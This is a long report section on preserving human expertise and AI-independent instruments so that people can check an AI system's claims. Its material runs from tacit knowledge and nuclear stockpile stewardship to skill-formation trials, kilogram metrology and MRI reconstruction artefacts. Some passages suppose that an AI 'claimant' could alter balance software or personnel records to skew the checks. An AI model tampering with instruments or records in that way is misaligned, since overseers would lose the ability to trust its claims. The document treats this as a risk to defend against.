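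## How expertise is passed on and how many experts are enough

Drills and real checks can keep the agency's toxicologists in practice, but they will eventually retire, so a human-operable base that outlasts one generation has to train their successors. Sociologists who have watched scientists try to learn a technique from documents give reasons to doubt the cheapest plan, which would be to write down everything the toxicologists know and let newcomers read it when the need arises.

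### What documents leave out

In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins followed British laboratories that were trying to build a TEA laser, a powerful gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had recently announced. He reported in *The TEA Set* (1974) that no laboratory had built a working one from published articles alone. Every team that succeeded had been in personal contact with people who already had a working laser. Advice from well-informed people who had never built a working one was not enough.

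Part of the trouble was that for a while nobody realised the wire between a capacitor and an electrode had to be short. A team that copied the layout of a working laser got the length right without thinking about it, but a team that worked from the circuit diagram might not, because circuit diagrams do not show wire length.

This kind of know-how is tacit knowledge. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, contrast it with explicit knowledge, which people can put into words or symbols and so store and copy. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes their definition of tacit knowledge as knowledge that nobody has formulated explicitly and perhaps nobody can. Bisht and colleagues give laboratory examples, such as knowing which reagents vary between suppliers, which published protocols need unpublished adjustments,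 and when a result looks too clean.

Some know-how is missing from the literature only because nobody bothered to record it. Journals rarely print failed attempts. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which chemists trained a program on unpublished failed attempts to make crystals. The program then predicted the right conditions better than experienced chemists did. A base could preserve a good deal of know-how by recording its failures. But its staff could not record a detail, such as the length of a wire, if they did not know it mattered.

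MacKenzie and Spinardi applied this to the atomic bomb. They recall in an article for The Independent that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. Los Alamos eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that if design work stopped and nobody learned it from the people who had done it, the world would in an important though qualified sense have "uninvented" nuclear weapons, and anyone who started again would be partly reinventing them. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats this kind of forgetting as a goal because it would make disarmament harder to reverse.

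Soviet spies supplied detailed descriptions of the American plutonium bomb, but the Soviet Union did not test a copy until 1949. A shortage of plutonium probably explains much of that delay.

### Weapons designers who cannot test

The United States has since run something close to an experiment on the question. It stopped explosive nuclear testing in September 1992, and its three weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, then had to keep thousands of ageing warheads working without detonating any.

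The US Stockpile Stewardship programme replaces nuclear tests with several kinds of partial evidence. Technicians take some warheads apart every year to look for decay. Physicists take X-ray pictures of mock warheads as they implode, and compress small amounts of plutonium in tunnels in Nevada without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. Supercomputers simulate whole explosions, and designers compare the simulations with records of more than a thousand past tests. Each year the laboratory directors tell the government whether the weapons still work and whether a nuclear test is needed to be sure.

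Preserving design expertise was a separate task. In the 1990s Los Alamos set up an internal school in which people who had designed and tested weapons taught people who probably never would. The archive also helps, since trainees can calculate how an old device should have behaved and then look up what it did. Los Alamos and Livermore, which both design nuclear explosives, review each other's work. The government has also tried to give them new design work. From 2005 the two laboratories competed to design a Reliable Replacement Warhead, and Livermore won in 2007, but Congress then cut off the money. In 2015 Congress ordered a standing programme of design and prototyping exercises so that staff would practise the whole job, not only maintenance.

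Gusterson (2005), an anthropologist who studied the laboratories, reported that new designs no longer reached production and that using a different epoxy in an old weapon could frighten a design team. In other ways the work had become harder, because designers had to make sense of test data from the 1950s and 1960s that had sat in filing cabinets for decades.

The programme's best-known loss of skill involved Fogbank, the code name for a classified material in the W76, a warhead for submarine missiles. The Y-12 plant in Tennessee stopped making Fogbank in 1989 and later shut down the production line. In 2000 the government decided to refurbish the W76 and needed the material again. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2009 that the weapons agency had kept few records of the process and that almost everyone who knew it had retired or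 left. The agency spent years and an extra 69 million dollars before Y-12 could make acceptable material.

Los Alamos later explained that one cause of the trouble was an impurity in the original raw material that turned out to be essential. A better cleaning process had removed it from the modern supply, so the new workers followed the old recipe and got the wrong product. Neither fuller records nor keeping the old workers would have helped, because the old workers had not known about the impurity either. Unbroken production probably would have helped, because workers would have noticed a bad batch soon after the supply changed, while they still had good ones for comparison.

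For fiscal year 2024, Congress gave the National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the US nuclear weapons complex, about $19 billion for weapons work. The complex employs more than 50,000 people. Most of the money goes to refurbishing warheads and rebuilding factories. The research, experiments and computing that replace nuclear tests cost roughly $3 billion a year. Only a small part of that pays designers, but they could not stay competent without the work the rest pays for.

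Whether the weapons designers have stayed competent is in dispute. JASON, a scientific panel that advises the US government, concluded in 2009 that the laboratories could extend the life of their warheads for decades with no expected loss of confidence. The panel also worried that an unstable programme and a sense that the work no longer mattered were putting the expertise at risk. MacKenzie and Spinardi had earlier asked how long judgment would survive once the people who had seen full tests were gone. That is hard to settle without a test, because the people who vouch for the designers and their codes are other designers.

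The National Ignition Facility, a giant laser that opened at Livermore in 2009, has provided one fairly good outside check on the designers' predictions. The laboratory's simulations indicated that the laser would ignite a pellet of fusion fuel by 2012, but it did not do so until December 2022. A fuel pellet differs from a warhead, and the warhead codes draw on a thousand tests, but the designers were still wrong by ten years on a large question that they could test by experiment.

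A base for checking AI claims would find it easier to test its skills than the weapons laboratories do, because its toxicologists can dose real cells with a known poison and see whether they get the right answer. The laboratories' experience is more useful for showing what it takes to preserve expertise. Besides an archive, they needed apprentices, problems to work on and a second group able to criticise the first.

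### Trainees who never learn the work

The weapons laboratories could recruit young physicists who had learned physics without AI. A human-operable base hiring toxicologists ten years from now may get few applicants who have ever planned an experiment on their own. Researchers call this failure to learn a skill in the first place never-skilling, to distinguish it from losing a skill already learned.

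The trial closest to the base's situation involved professionals learning something new. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 mostly junior software engineers to learn Trio, an unfamiliar Python library. One group could use an AI assistant that would write the correct code on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent, according to a summary by Anthropic, which sells AI coding assistants. The AI group finished the coding task about two minutes sooner, a difference that chance could explain.

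The gap was largest on questions about debugging, a skill people need to catch an AI's mistakes. Shen and Tamkin suspect that the engineers without AI learned to debug because they made more errors and had to fix them. Within the AI group, people who asked the assistant to explain things averaged 65 percent or more on the quiz, and people who handed it the work averaged below 40 percent. These subgroups had two to seven members each, and people chose their own way of working, so the stronger learners may have asked better questions. The quiz came straight after the task, so it did not measure what the engineers would have remembered a month later.

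Hamsa Bastani and colleagues published a larger trial in 2025, with nearly 1,000 mathematics students at a Turkish high school. Its four 90-minute sessions covered about 15 percent of the semester's curriculum, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some students practised with a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, and others with only textbooks and notes. The chatbot raised practice scores by 48 percent, according to Tsipursky's *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (2026). In the exam afterwards, which everyone took without AI, the students who had used the chatbot did 17 percent worse than those who had practised without it.

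*Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*, from Knowledge at Wharton, describes another group that used a version with input from teachers, which gave hints instead of solutions. Their practice scores rose by 127 percent, and they did about as well in the exam as the students without AI. The guidance seems to have removed the harm, but there is no sign that students learned more than they would have from a textbook. Practice scores alone would have overstated how much this version helped them learn.

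*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports trials with 1,222 people. In one, participants from an online platform solved fraction problems, and some participants had an AI assistant that already had the answers. The assistant was then removed without warning, and people who had used it solved 57 percent of the last three problems, against 74 percent in the control group. This comparison was flawed because the researchers had dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, and weak participants with AI could pass that bar by copying. When the researchers repeated the trial and screened everyone beforehand without AI, the gap shrank to 71 against 77 percent.

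The deficit came from people who had mostly asked for answers. They solved 65 percent of the problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76 percent, about the same as the control group. The session lasted about 15 minutes, too short a time for participants to forget fractions. They probably made less effort once the help was gone, especially as their pay did not depend on the result. These trials are therefore weak evidence about whether trainees acquire a skill over several years.

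In other studies, AI help has raised unaided skill. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, describes a supervised trial by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people, in which access to an AI assistant raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained a week later, though it faded among those who had used the assistant to write text for them. In another trial that Fan reviews, 968 people practised empathic conversation while an AI judged their attempts, and they improved by almost one standard deviation. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, people who practised mathematics with hints from ChatGPT improved by 17 percent, while those who got no help improved by about 2 percent. The difference between ChatGPT's hints and a human tutor's was not statistically significant. Tsipursky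 also cites a study of 5,172 customer-support agents, some of whom kept part of their productivity gains when the AI that suggested replies went down.

Fan thinks the results depend on who does the mental work, but calls this a strong candidate explanation and not an established one, because no trial has randomly assigned how people think. The explanation fits an older finding in the psychology of learning, that practice which feels harder often leaves more lasting skill. There is little long-term evidence. In one trial Fan cites, 120 students took a surprise test after 45 days, and those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than the others. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) found that newer cohorts of people training for elite skill practise in a way that resembles AI-assisted work, but its analysis does not show that AI caused the change.

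For the base, this suggests that trainees can have AI explain a dose-response curve or quiz them on it, as long as they plan and run the experiments themselves. None of these trials looked at what happens when the AI that teaches toxicology is also the claimant, or learned from it. Trainees may then never hear of the method that would expose its errors. Human teachers, or at least old textbooks, should cover the skills the checks depend on.

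Trainees also need jobs. Junior staff have usually learned by doing routine work, which employers may well hand to AI first. Fan cites economists who model this loss and early studies that find less junior hiring at firms that adopt AI. A base would have to pay people to do beginners' work that nobody else needs them to do.

### How many people a skill needs

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich offered a way to think about how many experts are enough in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004). He tried to explain why Aboriginal Tasmanians, whom rising seas cut off from mainland Australia around 10,000 years ago, seem to have lost bone tools and other techniques that people on the mainland kept.

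In his model, a generation of N learners all try to copy the most skilled person of the generation before. The most common result falls short of that person's skill by α, which is larger for harder skills. Results also vary through luck, talent and experiment, and β measures the spread. Occasionally a learner surpasses the master, and this happens more often when there are more learners.

Henrich assumed that the results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail. On that curve the best of N people stands, on average, β ln N above the mean of the group. The average learner who copies that best person ends up α − εβ below them, where ε is Euler's constant, about 0.577. From one generation to the next the mean therefore changes as follows:

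change in mean skill = −α + β(ε + ln N)

The skill holds steady when this is zero, which happens at a group size of

N* = exp(α/β − ε)

If the typical shortfall is seven times the spread (α/β = 7), the group needs about 616 people to keep the skill alive. It needs about 4,550 at a ratio of 9, 83 at 5, and 11 at 3, so a dozen toxicologists could sustain only a fairly easy skill. These ratios are illustrative, since nobody appears to have measured α or β for dosing cell cultures.

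How N* changes with the ratio α/β is more useful than its specific values. Each reduction of the ratio by one cuts N* by a factor of about 2.7. Good teaching lowers α, and letting trainees try their own methods raises β, so a small base could gain more from better training than from doubling its staff. N counts everyone a learner could copy, so a dozen toxicologists who regularly visit university laboratories belong to a larger group than a dozen who work at a closed site. N* is only the size at which skill holds steady on average, so a group of exactly that size could still lose the skill through bad luck.

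Vaesen, Collard and colleagues argued in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016) that the model links population to skill only under implausible conditions, and that its predictions conflict with the archaeological and ethnographic record. The model assumes, for instance, that everyone learns from the best person in the whole population, but children in small societies learn mostly from parents and other relatives. The anthropologist Dwight Read has argued that the Tasmanians' simple tools suited how they lived, in which case there may be no loss to explain. In support of the model, Derex and colleagues (2013) had groups of 2 to 16 people learn to make virtual arrowheads and fishing nets, and found that larger groups were better at keeping the harder technique.

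A modern laboratory fits the copying assumption better than a band of hunter-gatherers does, because trainees can usually find out who is good. But a laboratory also has manuals, films and reference samples, which the model leaves out and which should reduce the number of experts the laboratory needs. It can also turn away people who fail to reach a standard. The formula is therefore a poor basis for setting a staffing level.

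Turnover gives a more practical minimum. Suppose the agency wants 12 toxicologists, each of whom stays ten years after four years of training. It has to replace 1.2 people a year, so it needs about five trainees at any time and enough bench work for all of them. If people stayed thirty years, it would need only one or two trainees, but then a single resignation could stop the skills from being passed on.

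### The knowledge-collapse model

Henrich's model assumes that learners always do their best. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) examines what happens to a community's knowledge when AI removes people's reason to make an effort.

In one model, a good decision takes both general and specific knowledge. An official deciding whether a town should close a well, for example, needs general knowledge of how solvents harm people and specific knowledge of that well. People acquire both through the same effort. Someone who works hard on the case learns about the well, which is the reward, and also adds a little to what everyone knows about solvents. Nobody takes that second benefit into account, because each person's contribution is tiny. When an AI gives accurate advice about the well, people have less reason to work on the case, so they also contribute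 less to general knowledge.

General knowledge also goes out of date. Acemoglu and colleagues write X for the stock of it, measured by how precisely the community can estimate something that keeps changing. The next generation's stock, X′, follows from

1/X′ = 1/(X + λIe) + Σ²

Here e is each person's effort, I is the number of people who pool what they learn, λ is how much general knowledge a unit of effort yields, and Σ² is how much the world changes in one period.

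Knowledge can collapse only if the elasticity of effort is above 4. This elasticity is the percentage by which people cut their effort when its payoff falls by one percent. Suppose X, the stock of general knowledge, is already small and falls to a quarter of its level. Change in the world then destroys only a sixteenth as much knowledge, so a sixteenth of the old effort would hold the stock steady. But the payoff from effort has halved, because specific knowledge is worth less to people who have little general knowledge to go with it. With an elasticity of 2, effort falls to a quarter of its old level, more than the sixteenth needed, and knowledge recovers. With an elasticity of 6, effort falls to a sixty-fourth, and knowledge keeps shrinking to nothing.

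When the elasticity is above 4, a community's general knowledge can settle either at a high level or at zero, depending on whether it starts above or below a threshold. More accurate AI lowers the high level and raises the threshold until, at a critical accuracy, the two meet. Beyond that accuracy, knowledge falls to zero wherever it started. The collapse is abrupt, so a community might see only a mild decline until shortly before it. When the elasticity is below 4, more accurate AI still reduces general knowledge, but there is no such tipping point.

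Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that welfare rises with the AI's accuracy up to a point and then falls, and they suggest that regulators might deliberately make its advice less accurate. This would be delicate because, by their formula for communities that share very widely, the best accuracy in the collapse-prone case is more than 80 percent of the accuracy at which knowledge collapses. They also show that better sharing of what people learn always helps.

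In *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) point out that nobody has measured the elasticity of effort, on which all this depends. A value of 4 means that people cut their effort by about a third when the payoff drops by a tenth. That seems high for doctors or engineers, who must keep up to protect their licences and reputations, and Acemoglu and colleagues themselves say that minimum years of training make effort less elastic. Kallel and El Louadi also object that the main version of the model assumes AI adds nothing to general knowledge, although AlphaFold's protein structures clearly add to it. They note that people have feared each new aid to thought since Plato worried about writing, and they doubt that any company would agree to make its product worse.

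There is some evidence for this mechanism. Questions on Stack Overflow, a public forum for programmers, fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT appeared. But Kallel and El Louadi point out that programmers may be doing the same reasoning in private chats, where researchers cannot count it. The objection about AlphaFold matters less for a human-operable base than for society at large, because knowledge that only AI systems can extend or apply will not help people who have to work without them.

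In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that everyone in the model is the same. Real communities include older specialists whose main job is to keep and teach knowledge, much as grandmothers in foraging societies fed and taught children who were not their own. An AI that answers today's question does not remove these specialists' reason to work. Robbins argues that if the model includes even a few such people, zero knowledge is no longer a steady state.

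The base's specialists would fill the same role as Robbins's grandmothers, but for pay, and this is one of the better arguments for having a base. A small, steady inflow keeps the community's knowledge from falling to zero, but that knowledge may still settle only a little above zero. Acemoglu and colleagues find this when AI-generated data provides the inflow. The inflow counts only if the specialists share what they learn, because results kept inside the base add nothing to what people outside it know.

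### Examining people without AI

The people running the base need to know who can still do the work, and everyday output is a poor guide. Fan cites a learning platform with 3.2 million recorded interactions, where students' unsupervised results rose after ChatGPT's release and their supervised results fell. Fan proposes measuring what people can do unaided before and after a period of AI use, on unfamiliar problems and after a delay. For the base, that means examining people when they join and at intervals afterwards, with questions they have not seen.

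One form of examination is a live analysis. The candidate sits in a room with no network connection, gets raw readings, a laboratory notebook and perhaps an old statistics program, and has to decide in front of the examiners whether the data support a claim. Some of the data sets contain a planted fault. Part of the examination should take place at the laboratory bench, because tacit skill cannot be tested on paper.

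Using more test cases reduces the chance that a weak candidate passes by luck. Suppose a competent toxicologist catches 80 percent of planted faults and one who has lost the skill catches half. With ten cases and a pass mark of seven, about one in six weak candidates would pass. With twenty cases and a pass mark of fourteen, only about one in seventeen would, though about one in eleven competent candidates would fail.

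An oral defence tests whether a candidate understands the reasoning behind her work. Examiners ask why she chose her doses, what result would have changed her mind, and what she would conclude if the solvent had evaporated from half the plates. Someone who has memorised a report, or had an AI write it, can often answer the first question but not the ones that follow. Oral examinations also reward confident talkers. Medical schools reduce this problem by sending every student through the same series of timed stations, where examiners mark against a checklist. The base could do the same and have two examiners score each answer separately.

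These examinations work only if the examiners still have the skill themselves. If they have lost it, they will pass whoever speaks most fluently. The base could bring in examiners from a second laboratory, just as Los Alamos and Livermore review each other's designs, and occasionally test the examiners on finding planted faults too.

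## How instruments can be kept independent of AI

A toxicologist who passes such an examination can still get a wrong answer from an instrument she cannot check. To dose her cultures, she weighs out 100 milligrams of the solvent and dissolves it in a measured volume of water. If the balance reads 10 percent high, the cells get less solvent than she thinks, and the solvent looks safer than it is. A claimant that could alter the balance's software could cause this error without changing her protocol.

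### Following a reading back to its unit

Traceability protects a person using a balance. It is an unbroken chain of calibrations, each with a stated uncertainty, from a reading back to the definition of its unit. To check the balance, she puts a steel weight of known mass on it and reads the display. A calibration laboratory measured the weight by comparing it with a more accurate one. That laboratory checks its own weights against those of a national measurement institute, and many national institutes check theirs at the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) near Paris.

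Every comparison adds some uncertainty, and laboratories list the contributions in an uncertainty budget. *Key comparison of kilogram realizations* (Stock, Conceição and colleagues, 2026) gives one for 1-kilogram weights that national institutes sent to BIPM, which weighed them in a vacuum in 2025. Each figure is a standard uncertainty, so the true value should lie within that distance of the measured value about two times in three.

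| Source of uncertainty | Micrograms |
|---|---|
| Position of the weight in the weighing machine | 1 |
| Height of the weight's centre of gravity | 0.2 |
| Random scatter | 0.5 |
| Drift of BIPM's reference weight in the vacuum | 1 |
| Moving the reference weight from air to vacuum | 1 |
| Mass of the reference weight relative to the old prototype kilogram | 6 |
| Mass of the prototype relative to today's definition | 10 |

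These errors are independent, so one may partly cancel another. The combined uncertainty is therefore the square root of the sum of their squares:

√(1² + 0.2² + 0.5² + 1² + 1² + 6² + 10²) = √139.3 ≈ 12 micrograms

Simply adding the entries would have given almost 20 micrograms. The two largest alone give 11.7, so more careful weighing at BIPM would barely improve the total. The formula does not work for errors with a common cause. If the errors behind the two largest entries always rose and fell together, those entries would contribute 16 micrograms.

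Twelve micrograms in a kilogram is 12 parts in a billion. The toxicologist's balance might be accurate to 0.1 milligrams in 100 milligrams, which is more than 80,000 times coarser, so she would never notice an ordinary error at the top of the chain. A human-operable base can do most of its work with far less accuracy than a national institute has, and its operators have more reason to worry about errors in their own balances than about errors at the top of the chain.

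A steel weight helps keep measurement independent of AI because it has no software, and it keeps its mass well. Of the 18 weights that institutes sent to BIPM, 15 had changed by no more than 10 micrograms when their owners weighed them again at home. But one steel weight from the Chinese institute gave a result 195 micrograms away from its companion's, and nobody found out why. A laboratory with only one weight would not have noticed the discrepancy.

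BIPM guards against such changes by using some of its 12 working weights less often than others (Stock and Davidson, 2026, *Report on the Calculation of the CCM Consensus Value for the Kilogram*). Staff use six for everyday calibrations, compare those once a year with three that they seldom handle, and check those three every five years against another three that they handle even less. These comparisons reveal wear on the everyday weights. The health agency could do the same with a few sets of steel weights, keeping the rarely used ones in a locked cupboard.

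### Units that a laboratory can make for itself

Until 20 May 2019, every chain of mass calibrations ended at one object, a platinum-iridium cylinder at the BIPM called the International Prototype of the Kilogram. Its mass was one kilogram by definition. Anyone who doubted a national weight had to compare it with that cylinder or one of its copies.

The revised International System of Units (SI) defines the kilogram by fixing the value of a constant of nature, the Planck constant h, which relates the energy of light to its frequency. Its value is now exactly 6.62607015 × 10⁻³⁴ joule seconds, and a joule second is a kilogram times a square metre per second. Earlier definitions had already fixed the metre and the second through the speed of light and the frequency of a transition in caesium atoms, so fixing h determines the kilogram.

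Realising a unit means producing a quantity whose value agrees with the unit's definition within a known uncertainty. BIPM's *Mise en pratique for the definition of the kilogram in the SI* (2021), the official guide, describes two methods for realising the kilogram but leaves the choice of experiment open, and it allows any laboratory with the means to do so. In principle, a country that was cut off from the BIPM, or that didn't trust its existing weights, could re-establish its unit of mass through physics experiments.

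The Kibble balance compares a weight with an electromagnetic force. It works in two modes. In the first, a current I flows through a coil of wire in a magnetic field, and the operator adjusts it until the upward force on the coil balances the weight:

m g = I B l

Here m is the mass, g the local acceleration of gravity, B the strength of the field and l the length of the wire. B and l are hard to measure accurately, so the second mode gets rid of them. The operator moves the same coil through the same field at a speed v and measures the voltage U across its ends:

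U = v B l

The product B l is the same in both equations and cancels:

m = I U / (g v)

Laser instruments measure the speed, and a separate instrument measures gravity. The electrical quantities lead to the Planck constant through two quantum effects. One of them relates a voltage to a frequency through 2e/h, where e is the charge of an electron, and the other gives a resistance in terms of h/e². When the operator expresses I and U in these terms, the charge cancels too:

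m = h b f² / (4 g v)

The frequency f and the pure number b come from the electrical measurements.

The silicon-sphere method counts atoms. Silicon atoms form a very regular crystal that consists of identical cubes, with eight atoms to each cube. If a sphere of pure silicon has volume V and each cube has an edge of length a, the number of atoms is

N = 8V / a³

A 1-kilogram silicon sphere, about 9.4 centimetres across, contains roughly 2 × 10²⁵ atoms. Physicists know the mass of one silicon atom accurately in terms of the Planck constant, so they multiply it by the number of atoms to get the mass of the sphere. They also have to measure the thin layer of oxide on the surface and allow for traces of other silicon isotopes.

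Neither method would suit the agency's laboratory. Only ten institutes took part in the latest comparison of kilograms, and a Kibble balance needs a vacuum chamber, lasers, computers and trained operators. The operators then have to transfer the result to ordinary weights, and the mass group at NIST, the US standards institute, had to develop a procedure for getting from vacuum to normal air pressure. One of BIPM's reference weights gained almost 5 micrograms when it returned to air after a month in vacuum. A base would probably leave all this to a national institute, though a government could cut that institute's budget. A base that allowed no computers would have to rely on its stock of weights.

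### How national institutes compare results

An institute that realises its own kilogram could be wrong without knowing it, so institutes check one another. In the latest comparison, six used Kibble balances, one used a variant called a joule balance and three used silicon spheres. Each determined the mass of one or two weights and sent them to BIPM, whose staff measured 468 differences in mass among them. BIPM averaged the results, giving the more precise ones more influence, to get a reference value. It publishes each institute's deviation from that value and the uncertainty of that deviation at the 95 percent level, as it did for the previous round in *CCM.M-K8.2021*.

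The result from Canada's institute was 20.2 micrograms above the reference value, just outside its 95 percent uncertainty of 19.8 micrograms. The other nine results were within their uncertainties. One narrow miss in ten is not unusual, and the results as a whole passed a consistency test.

National institutes do not yet supply the kilogram from their own experiments alone. In 2017, the eight available measurements of the Planck constant differed by as much as four standard uncertainties, so the international committee for mass asked institutes to use an agreed interim value. According to Stock and Davidson, the old prototype is 12 micrograms below a kilogram under the value in force since March 2026, with an uncertainty of 20 micrograms. The three comparisons so far put it about 15 micrograms below on average, but the committee limited the change from the previous value to 5 micrograms to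 keep the unit steady. An isolated institute could still provide a kilogram accurate to within a few tens of micrograms, which is more than enough for toxicology.

### Where machine learning enters a measurement

Mass is an easy case, but many modern instruments put several layers of software between the object and the reading. Suppose the AI system also claims that factory workers who breathed the solvent for years have no brain damage, and the agency decides to check with magnetic resonance imaging (MRI).

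In an MRI study of workers, the sample is a worker's head. An AI system that manages the personnel records could already influence the result by affecting whose heads are scanned. The sensors are coils that pick up faint radio signals from hydrogen nuclei in the tissue. Firmware, the software built into the scanner, controls the magnetic pulses, selects which signals to record and turns them into numbers. Each number describes how much of a striped pattern, with a certain spacing and direction, the image contains. Reconstruction software combines the patterns into an image, conventionally with a calculation called the inverse Fourier transform. Analysis software may then outline lesions or measure the volume of brain regions, and a radiologist or another AI system interprets the result.

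Machine learning is now used mainly in image reconstruction and the steps that follow it. According to *Artificial intelligence in imaging diagnosis of liver tumors*, major manufacturers already sell scanners in which a neural network trained on high-quality images reconstructs the picture. In MRI, this allows faster scans because the scanner can record fewer or noisier signals and the network makes up for what is missing.

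The agency may not be able to tell whether this has happened. Haller (2025), in *The current status of AI-accelerated MRI techniques in clinical use*, notes that manufacturers often build these tools into the scanner, which can make it unclear whether they are in use, and disclose little about how they work. In one example from the review, a brain scan took 3 minutes 38 seconds in the usual way and 45 seconds with a commercial AI tool, but several small lesions were harder to see in the faster scan. Lesions like these might be what the agency was looking for. Haller also warns that slight changes in contrast could bias measurements of brain volume when researchers compare new scans with old ones, as the agency would if it compared the workers with people scanned years ago.

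### Features that learned reconstruction adds or removes

In 2020, Antun and colleagues showed that changes too small to see in the raw data could make a neural network produce many kinds of false features, according to *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* (Kc, Zeng and colleagues, 2026). In that year's fastMRI challenge, a competition to reconstruct scans from incomplete data, some entries showed brain structures that did not exist.

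Kc and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration explain that such errors are harder to deal with than older ones because the image can look normal. Doctors recognise the streaks that a metal implant leaves on a computed tomography (CT) scan. But when the researchers used a network to sharpen a low-resolution CT image, it drew two loops of bowel where the patient had one. The picture looked normal, and the mistake was clear only beside the full-resolution original. Common measures of overall image quality can miss such errors because almost all of the image is right.

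*Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (2026) shows one scan in which the reconstruction added a fold to the brain and another in which it removed evidence of torn cartilage in a knee. Li and Rosellon-Inclan (2025), in *CHEM*, found plausible but false features in astronomical images that neural networks had sharpened.

How often this happens in practice is less clear. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) quotes a clinical study of a commercial MRI product in which image quality was good or fair in 94.5 percent of the accelerated scans, but 84.8 percent contained artefacts that the standard scans did not. That figure counts artefacts of every kind, so it does not mean that most scans showed false lesions, though a few of the artefacts could have passed for disease. Haller thinks that invented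 or vanishing lesions are probably rare at the speeds recommended for clinical use, but that researchers have hardly studied them. Of the 93 studies of commercial products in Haller's review, only 27 clearly analysed small lesions.

A better-looking image does not necessarily help the person reading it. In *Deep learning reconstruction enhances image quality in contrast-enhanced CT venography*, readers rated the deep-learning images of leg veins as better overall, but their detection of blood clots did not differ significantly from that with conventional images. *Deep-learning reconstruction for noncontrast head computed tomography* reports how well doctors could distinguish stroke patients from others, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With deep-learning reconstruction, trainee radiologists improved from 0.844 to 0.888, while specialists in brain imaging fell from 0.911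 to 0.857. No single reader's change was statistically significant, so this is only a hint. If it is right, deep-learning images could make a base's most experienced readers less accurate, perhaps because they learned to read images with a different texture.

### Remedies and their limits

The agency can save the scanner's raw data and also reconstruct the image by a conventional method. Kc and colleagues automate the comparison with a program that moves a small window across the learned image and the conventional one and flags places where the two differ too much at medium levels of detail. People then look at those places. But the program needs a conventional image made from complete data, which accelerated scanning is meant to avoid collecting. Manufacturers may also store the raw data in a proprietary format, and if the firmware has already altered the data, the fault will appear in both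 images.

Incomplete data impose a more basic limit. If two brains, one with a cyst and one without, produce raw data that differ by less than the noise, no method can tell from the data alone which brain was scanned. Iagaru and colleagues built such cases by pasting a cyst or extra blood vessels from one scan into another, adjusting them so that the incomplete data barely changed. The network's reconstruction did not show the added details. If they had been real, the scan would have missed them, and comparing the reconstruction with the raw data would not have revealed the error, because an image without them also fitted the data.

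They also trained a network to sharpen blurred handwritten digits, leaving out some digits during training. It turned a 4 into a 9 that was consistent with the blurred input to within the noise. Iagaru and colleagues prove that the gaps in the measurement limit how large such false details can be. Taking a fuller measurement is therefore a better safeguard than examining a sparse one more closely.

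For the agency, that means longer scans and conventional reconstruction. Conventional methods also lose information when data are scarce. *A Tutorial on MRI Reconstruction* (2025) notes that they may smooth away fine structure, but describes these losses as visible. A radiologist who sees a blurred image knows not to rely on it. Bainbridge likewise wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. Longer scans would burden a busy hospital, but the agency might need to scan only a hundred workers.

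The base can also keep some instruments with simple or old electronics. These contain little software that a claimant could alter, but they become harder to repair as spare parts run out.

The most useful addition is a second method that relies on different physics. To check how much solvent is in her flask, the toxicologist could weigh it and also measure how strongly the solution absorbs infrared light. Altered software in the balance would not affect the infrared measurement. A different type of scan of the workers' brains on the same machine would be a weaker check. In the clinical study that Iagaru and colleagues quote, other scans from the same examinations showed that suspicious spots were not lesions, but the same scanner had made those images too. Tests of the workers' memory and reaction times would be more independent, although they might miss small lesions. The second method is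 often less sensitive than the first, and some claims may have no second method. Each additional method is also another skill that the base's staff have to maintain.

### Why agreement between unrelated methods is strong evidence

A Kibble balance and a silicon sphere have different sources of error. The balance can be wrong if its coil is misaligned, its magnet drifts or its operators have the wrong value for local gravity. The sphere can be wrong if its oxide layer is thicker than its owners think or its crystal has flaws. When the two methods give the same mass, either both are right or two unrelated faults have produced the same error.

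If each method independently had an undetected fault one time in 20, and two faulty results agreed one time in ten, the methods would agree on a wrong mass only once in 4,000 trials (1/20 × 1/20 × 1/10). Weighing the object twice on the same balance would give a wrong mass one time in 20, and the second weighing would not reveal the fault.

Disagreement between methods is informative too. In the mid-2000s the two routes to the kilogram differed by nearly one part in a million, which was a main reason the unit was not redefined then. Averaging the results of the latest comparison separately for each method gives a difference between the balances and the spheres of about 13 micrograms, or 13 parts in a billion, with a standard uncertainty of about 14 micrograms.

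The comparisons also helped expose a persistent gap between two of the most precise institutes. In 2021 the results from Canada's Kibble balance and from the spheres at PTB, the German institute, differed by 50 micrograms, nearly three times the combined standard uncertainty. PTB later found that its software for analysing X-ray measurements of the spheres' surfaces had overestimated the background signal, which made the surface layers seem lighter than they were. The correction added about 14 micrograms to the mass of each sphere. In the latest round the gap was 28 micrograms. Repeating the X-ray measurements with the same software would not have uncovered the error.

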